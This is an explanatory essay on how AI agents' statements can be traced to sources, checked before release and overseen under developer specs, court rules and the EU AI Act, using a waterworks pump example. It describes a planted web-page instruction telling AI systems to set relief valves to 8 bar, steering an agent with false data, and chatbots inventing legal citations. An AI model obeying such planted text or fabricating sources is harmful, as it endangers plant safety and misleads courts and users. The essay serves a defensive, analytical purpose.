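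The rule applies even to accurate models. If a model reads "6 bar" off a photograph of the pump's plate, the photograph is an observation but the reading is an interpretation. The plant's policy must then specify whether such readings are good enough to support a statement. This approach seems right as long as the agent keeps the photograph, because anyone who doubts the reading can check it against the photograph.

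### Three summaries of one document

Suppose the plant requires two independent sources for a pump's rating, and the agent finds three records that give 8 bar. The first is its own summary of a contractor's inspection report, the second is a handover note that another agent wrote from that summary, and the third is a search result that quotes the report. Because the records differ in author, date and wording, a system that only counted them would treat the requirement as met, although all three come from the same report.

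He and Yu call this false corroboration. Their design traces each item back to its roots, which are the items that depend on nothing earlier in the record. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the accepted roots of items $u$ and $v$, the two are independent only if

$$R_u\neq\emptyset,\qquad R_v\neq\emptyset,\qquad R_u\cap R_v=\emptyset$$

All three notes have the inspection report as their only root, so they count as one source and the agent may not state the rating. A photograph of the plate would have a different root and, if it also showed 8 bar, would give the agent its second source. If it showed 6 bar, neither figure would have enough support, and the agent would have to say so.

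Miscounting sources can create a lot of false confidence. Like the better reviewer's approval in the earlier example, a report that is three times as likely to give 8 bar when it is right as when it is wrong would raise a 60 percent probability to 82 percent. Counting the three notes as separate reports would give

$$\frac{0.6\times 3^3}{0.6\times 3^3+0.4}=\frac{16.2}{16.6}\approx 0.98$$

The method can use only recorded links, so it can show that two items are not independent because they share a root, but it can't show that they are independent. If the inspector and a dealer's website both copied 8 bar from the same old catalogue and nobody recorded it, the report and the website will look like separate roots.

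### The check before release

A model can still invent something while writing, even if its memory is in perfect order. He and Yu therefore put a check between the model's draft and the user:

1. The software divides the draft into separate claims.
2. It looks up each claim among the items that this recipient may see. The result is "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", with flags for claims that are in conflict, out of date or withheld.
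3. It releases a claim only if the claim exactly matches a supported item, includes any necessary qualification and may go to this recipient.
4. Otherwise it asks the model for a revision or gives a standard reply, for example that it has no record.

The agent has to give the same standard reply whether a record is missing or secret, at least where secrecy matters. If it told the contractor that he wasn't allowed to see a record, he would learn that one exists. The check also enforces limits on use, so consent that the operator gave for one task or one colleague does not extend to others. But it covers only what the agent says. Controlling what the agent does would take a similar check on tool calls, perhaps using labels like those of Zhan and colleagues, which cut unpermitted actions by a factor of about nine.

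He and Yu tested a simplified version on 24 cases that they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, the agent should not have made the statement without qualification because, for example, it came from a guess or relied on an expired permission. The other five statements had proper support.

| Release rule | Unsafe statements released without qualification | Supported statements released |
|---|---|---|
| Release anything stored or generated | 19 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
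| Check source tags only | 18 of 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Full check | 0 of 19 | 5 of 5 |

These results show that the program does what its designers intended in cases they thought of, but not how often it would fail in use. The first comparison rule released all 24 statements, and the second stopped only one.

No language model took part in the test either. Someone had already separated the claims and traced their sources before the program received them, so the test left out the first step of the check. That step may well be the hardest, because a sentence can imply something without stating it. For example, "I'll make it public again" implies that the data was public before. He and Yu also prove that the check releases only claims that satisfy its rules, but they assume that the software finds every claim and judges each one correctly.

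Errors in that step would block true statements and let false ones through. Suppose an agent drafts 900 supported statements and 100 unsupported ones, and the check misjudges 5 percent of each. The check will block 45 supported statements and release five unsupported ones. He and Yu accept that too many needless refusals would count against the design, as would a simpler rule that worked equally well.

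### Answers limited to sources the agent has opened

*Agent Zero Memory* uses a related check when an agent answers questions about a user's conversations and files. Every stored item has an origin, a creation time and a pointer to its evidence. The agent may cite only items it opened while working on the question, and the cited items must support every claim in the answer. If it can't find such items, it must abstain. The paper calls this a citation lock and concludes that "fabrication is structurally excluded".

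That conclusion is too strong, because although ordinary code can stop the agent from citing something it never opened, a language model still has to judge what the item supports, as with MemIR's links to passages. An assistant could open the right data sheet, cite it and still copy the limit from the next pump's row, though the operator would at least know which page to check.

The system scored 93.60 percent on LoCoMo and 95.60 percent on LongMemEval, a similar test. Researchers at Zero Labs, which built the system, ran each test once, and a language model graded the answers. On LongMemEval, the system led the next-best one by fewer than four of 500 questions, and the researchers took the other system's score from a published report instead of running it themselves. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, cites an audit that found errors in about 6.4 percent of LoCoMo's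 reference answers. A system that answered every LoCoMo question correctly would therefore score about the same as this one.

The scores also measure the whole system, so they don't isolate the lock's effect. The researchers varied the language model and the search method but never switched the lock off. They don't report how often the citations supported the answers, or how often the system abstained when it should have.

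### Trust limited by the channel

Nous, the memory system that Singh built, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. A new report changes these probabilities by an amount that depends on its reliability:

$$r=\min(\text{provenance},\ \text{content})$$

The provenance score depends on the channel that delivered the report. The content score depends on the report's wording, so "confirmed" raises it and "maybe" lowers it. The formula takes the smaller of the two scores, so confident wording can't raise a report above its channel's score. Singh shows that this limit is necessary, since false claims in confident wording received an average content score of 0.96 and hedged ones received 0.25.

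If a fact has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it gives by $r/(1-r)$, where $r$ is the report's reliability. A reliability of 0.9 multiplies the odds by nine, and a reliability of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. A reliability of 0.2 cuts the odds to a quarter of what they were, so the report is evidence against the value it gives, and repeating it makes that value even less probable.

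In a simulation, four trusted observations established a value, and then up to 50 false reports arrived through a channel with a score of 0.2. Nous never adopted the false value. Three simpler methods adopted it every time there were ten or more false reports. One kept the latest value, one took the majority value, and one trusted confident wording.

The main drawback of the same arithmetic is that a true correction from a low-trust channel counts against itself. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100 to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent where there was most noise. If an apprentice with that score ran a proper pressure test and reported the right figure, the agent would become less confident in it. This makes sense only if his reports are wrong more often than right. In the two-value case, raising every low score to 0.5 would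 still stop the false reports, but his test would then have no effect on the agent's confidence.

Singh reports that the protection holds for channel scores up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55. That limit probably depends on the number of possible values. With three possible values, the update Singh describes would leave the odds unchanged at a score of one third, and at any higher score, enough repeated false reports would make the false value seem the most probable.

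The scores are another weak point, because the simulation gave every channel the right score, whereas a real plant would have to estimate it. When false reports came through a trusted tool and received the tool's score, they succeeded every time. To prevent this, the software has to carry the original source's score through every tool and summary, which requires the kind of tracing that He and Yu specify. Singh describes this requirement but doesn't build a general solution.

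A plant should also expect to lose some information when software turns text into structured facts. In a test with 30 facts about a code repository, questions about roughly one of them could no longer be answered. The benefit of the full calculation depends on how often sources disagree. On a sample of LoCoMo conversations, where sources seldom disagree, keeping the latest value worked about as well.

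### Keeping the model away from the number

The waterworks could avoid judging a model's figures by never letting the model supply any. *Never the Number* applies this rule to questions about a company's data. A language model interprets the request and prompts the user for missing details. Ordinary code then matches the completed request against a list of question templates, each with a database query that someone wrote in advance. The system shows the user the question in plain words, and the code runs the query once the user confirms it.

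If the operator asks about the limit on the transfer pump, the system might ask whether she means the maximum rated pressure listed for it in the equipment register. She confirms, and the database returns 6 bar. A model can word the reply, but code has to insert the number because the model could change it. If she asks whether the pump would survive a brief surge to 7 bar, no template fits, so the system declines and lists the nearest questions it can answer.

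*Never the Number* calls this structural abstention. In statistical abstention, a system produces an answer and then uses a confidence score, like those in the previous section, to estimate whether the answer is reliable enough to give. Structural abstention needs no such estimate, because the system cannot express an answer to a question outside its list.

It can also catch questions that have no correct answer. In the paper's sales database, one store could belong to several classes, so a total across two classes might count the same store twice. The system was designed to detect such requests and ask the user to resolve the conflict.

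With this method, users must trust the people who write the templates instead of the model. If one of them links "maximum rated pressure" to the column for test pressure, every answer to that question will be wrong but look right. The user may also confirm a question without reading it properly.

The main drawback is the number of questions the system can't answer. Suppose a model answers all of 1,000 questions and gets 950 right, while a template system answers 700, all correctly, and declines the rest. By choosing the template system, the plant would give up 250 right answers to avoid 50 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right one does good, which is easily true for questions about a relief valve but not for those in a brainstorming session.

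The evidence for the method comes from one system with a few thousand templates, which sales staff used for about two years. *Never the Number* gives no figures for the system's accuracy or use, so the case shows that a company can run such a system but not how many questions it declined. The paper recommends the method only where users can't inspect the query, questions recur in a few forms, and errors do more harm than refusals.

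### What an outsider still can't check

In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it, and ask where the record of each link comes from. The software can log that the assistant opened a data sheet before it answered "6 bar". The log can't directly show that the sheet supports the figure, because someone has to compare the two. It also can't show that the sheet influenced the answer, which usually takes a rerun or a similar test. If the assistant names the sheet as its source, that is only a declaration, which Wang and colleagues consider the weakest kind of link.

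Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found that few systems combined detailed records with several uses, such as verification, debugging and recovery. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tested the complete chain. They also found little sign that systems protected their records against later changes. This matters because an auditor often has to rely on a log that belongs to the company under audit. A digital signature can reveal later changes to a record, but not that the record was wrong when the software wrote it. Wang and colleagues found these works by following citations from 15 starting works, without a second independent coder, so they may have missed systems that do better.

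Research agents, which run experiments and write papers about them, have a similar problem. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined what 24 such systems made available to reviewers.

| What the developers provided | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Code | 83% |
| Random seeds or execution traces | 38% |
| Any method for checking that a result was new | 38% |

A reviewer can therefore usually run the program but often can't reconstruct the run behind a published result, or find out whether it was the best of many attempts. Nine of the systems worked in a closed loop, using each result to choose the next step. Only one of these had an external check on its results within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents. These figures are approximate because two coders agreed less often about novelty checks and autonomy than about released files,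 and developers may have run checks they didn't report.

### When the source is wrong

A complete and unaltered record can still trace a claim back to a misprint. If the manufacturer's data sheet gives 6 bar for a pump that can take only 5, none of the designs above would catch the error unless another source contradicted it.

Once someone discovers the mistake and the manufacturer withdraws the sheet, software can follow the record's links from the sheet to every claim that relied on it. In the design by He and Yu, a claim keeps its support only if at least one complete set of evidence for it contains nothing withdrawn. A handover note that took 6 bar from the sheet would lose its support, but a figure that also rested on separate pressure tests could keep its support.

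Withdrawing support for the figure doesn't reset the relief valve. The plant also needs a record of which actions relied on the figure. Without that record, someone has to go through the valve log and work out which settings came from the old sheet. Ding and colleagues describe rolling back the effects of a withdrawn claim as the rarest capability in the work they surveyed.

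## What do developers, courts and regulators require before an output is acted on?

Records like these help only if someone keeps and acts on them. Some rules require people or models to take care over an output, though their aims differ. AI developers publish rules for their own models, and the best known are OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025, since revised) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). US courts have rules about evidence and about what lawyers sign, and the EU's AI Act has rules about human oversight.

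| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' rules on obeying content | In use, but models follow them imperfectly | Permission to act |
| Developers' rules on uncertainty | In use, but models follow them imperfectly | Truth |
| Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Not in force | The reliability of the method behind the evidence |
| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | In force | Lawyers' answerability for what they file |
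| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or later | A person's ability to notice errors and stop them |

### Content that a model may read but not obey

Under the first version of OpenAI's Spec (OpenAI, 2024), the basic rule is that a model treats quoted text, file attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and must treat any instructions inside them as "information rather than instructions to follow". If an agent at the waterworks opens a web page containing an instruction for AI systems to set every relief valve to 8 bar, it may tell the operator about the page but may not adjust the valves.

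This rule governs who may instruct the agent, so it doesn't protect the agent from a page that contains no instruction but falsely gives the pump's limit as 8 bar. If the operator has asked the agent to set the valve to the pump's limit, the false figure leads to the same setting, even though the agent obeyed only her. An attacker who can't give an agent orders may therefore still be able to steer it with false information.

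OpenAI ranks instructions by "authority", its term for how much power they have to direct the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order since September 2025 has been Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline, and root-level instructions can come only from the Model Spec itself. A month later, OpenAI softened its rule on tools so that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. For example, a coding agent might reasonably follow an instruction in an error message to install a missing package.

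Anthropic's constitution has a similar rule. Claude takes instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs, or from agents that aren't principals, count as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but not follow them directly. Similarly, when an agent passes on an approval it couldn't give itself, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved. A handover note that the duty engineer has agreed to 8 bar would then be a reason to ask her, at least before an irreversible action.

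### Permission that runs out

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organized it around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the versions and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI now lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk, and a new subsection covers how a model should use memories and past conversations to understand what people want.

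Some of its examples concern the overgeneralized permissions that Liang and colleagues studied. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who has asked the model to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. If she later asks for a chocolate dessert, the model should check with her once and place the order if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it shouldn't ask, because her earlier request didn't apply to them. In another example, the model may pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking, but not an invoice with a problem in its bank details.

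These are sensible answers, but the same revision made one protection easier to remove. Mowshowitz notes that the principle on controlling side effects moved from the root level, which nobody can override in a conversation, to the user level, which the user can override. He regrets the change, though he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. It could matter if an agent saves a user's waiver without recording that it applied to only one task.

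A written rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. The answers were judged by language models, including models from the developers under test, so the actual gaps may be larger or smaller.

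### What a model should believe and how sure it should sound

Rules about what an AI may believe are looser than rules about what it must obey. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be skeptical of low-quality websites. The constitution leaves details, such as how to weigh search results of differing reliability, to separate guidelines.

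The difference is reasonable. Who may give an instruction depends on who is speaking, and software can often label that in advance, as Zhan and colleagues did for memories. No fixed ranking of channels can capture a source's reliability, because that depends on its record on the subject at hand. But this leaves the case of the false 8 bar figure mostly to the model's judgment.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to be open about uncertainty. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's August 2026 update to its Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty under the October revision includes being truthful about what the model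 knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

The 2024 Spec also ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is hard to dispute, but it doesn't determine when a model should answer. Suppose a hedged right answer earns 3 points, no answer earns 0 and a hedged wrong answer loses 1. The model should then give a hedged answer whenever it has more than a 25 percent chance of being right. If a hedged wrong answer loses 9 points instead, the threshold rises to 75 percent, even though the order is the same. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the instructions, which would set the threshold explicitly. A waterworks could choose a high target for questions about relief valves.

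### Machine-generated evidence in court

A court has to decide which evidence jurors may hear before they can decide what to believe. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The party offering it must show that four things are more likely than not:

1. The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
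3. It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
4. It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

Rule 702 covers only witnesses, so proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would have covered that output as a witness's testimony. Simple scientific instruments, such as an ordinary thermometer, would be exempt. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the drafting committee's example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis.

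This rule comes closest of those in the table to requiring warrant as a reliabilist understands it. Its fourth requirement also deals with the reference-class problem. The committee's draft note would have judges consider whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case. If the waterworks sued a supplier over a rare pump and offered an AI system's figure for the pump's pressure rating, the system's good score on pumps in general would not be enough. Meeting the standard would only let the jury hear the evidence, and the jurors could still reject it.

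LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the proposal redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that "machine-generated evidence" is too vague and, read literally, would include any computer printout. Other opponents worry that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without a human expert whom the other side could question.

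Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied to the last objection by saying that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She also suggested replacing the disputed phrase with "computer-generated conclusions", which would exclude the printout of an email. If she is right about the status quo, the charge of redundancy is much weaker, because the requirements for experts don't help when nobody calls an expert.

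Existing law has one rule that mentions accuracy. Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate the output of a process by showing that the process produces an accurate result. Authentication normally means showing that an item is what the party claims it is, for example that a printout came from the plant's vibration system. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines the criticism that this rule confuses authentication with reliability. He and Yu's design draws the same distinction, between source authentication and evidential support. But a memo to the rules committee warned that repealing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine-generated evidence.

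Proposed Rule 707 is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ran until February 16, 2026. According to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), the committee reviewed the proposal on May 7 and decided to gather more views rather than advance it, with a small conference on the draft planned for the fall. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years, or until mid-2029 at the earliest.

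### Citations that nobody looked up

Rule 707 would not apply to an invented precedent in a lawyer's brief, because a brief is argument, not evidence. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs and files a brief certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel held that existing rules give lawyers "a gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings, though he saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. Steven Schwartz had used ChatGPT for the research but was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without having read any of the cases it cited. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He found that they had acted in bad faith, partly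 because they stood by cases ChatGPT had invented after the court had questioned them.

The fine penalized the lawyers' conduct, and a court could also fault a lawyer whose unchecked citation turned out to be real. A lawyer who reads a case carefully but misjudges what it supports has usually met the duty, even though his claim is false. In this respect, Rule 11 holds lawyers answerable for their conduct more directly than it ensures that their claims are true. It gives them a strong reason to check, but only if they expect someone to notice when they don't.

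In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), fabricated citations nearly influenced a decision. A lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second firm, who put it into a brief without anyone at either firm checking it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that the citations had persuaded or at least intrigued him and that he looked them up to learn more. He ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 but did not penalize any individual lawyer.

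Checking that a cited case exists catches invented cases, but not real ones that don't support the claim, a problem Magesh and colleagues found with legal research tools. There is no reliable count of how often either kind of error reaches a court. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions about AI-fabricated material, but it can include only fabrications that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

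### Article 14 and the person in charge

The EU's AI Act is meant to put a capable person in place before anything goes wrong. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the water supply. The Act's introductory recitals give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example, so an AI system that sets relief valves would probably count as high-risk.

Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to this task must be able to:

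- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the system's output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop.

These abilities must be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances. Article 26 also requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, support and authority, which here means the power to overrule the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so the Act doesn't rely entirely on the overseer to ensure that outputs are true.

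None of these requirements is binding yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes water supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

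The clause on automation bias is unusual in naming a psychological tendency, but being aware of the bias does little to prevent it. Flawed recommendations misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI critically. The right to override an output helps only when the person has some reason to think the output is wrong.

### When a signature adds no warrant

A signature on a required check doesn't show whether the check was real or a formality. In 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a program that flagged mismatches. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report's account of the process.

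EU data protection rules on automated decisions already apply in some cases where a human is formally involved. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. This is so even when an employee of the lender signs the refusal.

Time alone can determine how useful a check is. Suppose the duty engineer has to approve 1,000 pressure settings from the system that gets 950 right, and checking a setting against the data sheet takes six minutes and always reveals any error.

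| What she does before signing | Time | Approved settings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | Almost none | 95.0% |
| Looks up 100 settings at random | 10 hours | 95.5% |
| Looks up the 100 settings for rare pumps | 10 hours | 98.1% |
| Looks up every setting | 100 hours | 100% |

If she signs everything, her approval adds nothing. Telling her which pumps are rare may help more than reminding her about automation bias. A rule that requires only her signature treats all four rows alike.

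She may also lack evidence. If she sees only the assistant's figure and explanation, she can check the figure no better than a second model without a data sheet could. For her check to be useful, the plant has to give her evidence that doesn't come from the assistant, such as a photograph of the pump's plate.

An operator with limited skill can still provide a useful check. When an operator who was right only 70 percent of the time independently agreed with the vibration system, the chance that its verdict was right rose from 90 to about 95 percent. But her disagreement would delay about a third of the verdicts, most of them right. Her agreement would add nothing if she were guessing, or if she were copying the system, however skilled she was.

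Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. In the bearing example, if a second operator was also right 70 percent of the time and judged independently, the verdicts that all three agreed on would be right 98 percent of the time. A second operator who signed because the first had signed would not improve accuracy.

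A check that adds no warrant can still serve the other aims. The signature can be the permission the plant's rules require, and it identifies who must answer for the setting. Developers use human review this way too. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's announcement of an image classifier that helps approved organizations find child sexual abuse material. According to the announcement, the classifier "does not replace human judgment", and the organizations remain responsible for reviewing its results and deciding what to do.

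That arrangement is fair if the reviewers have the time and training to disagree. If they don't, they are answerable for errors they had no realistic chance of catching, while the organization can say that a person checked the output. An employer can test this by adding known errors to the outputs and counting how many the reviewers approve. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require such a test. If the duty engineer approved 45 of 50 known errors, her signature would give the plant little reason to believe a setting was right, even though she would still be answerable for it.
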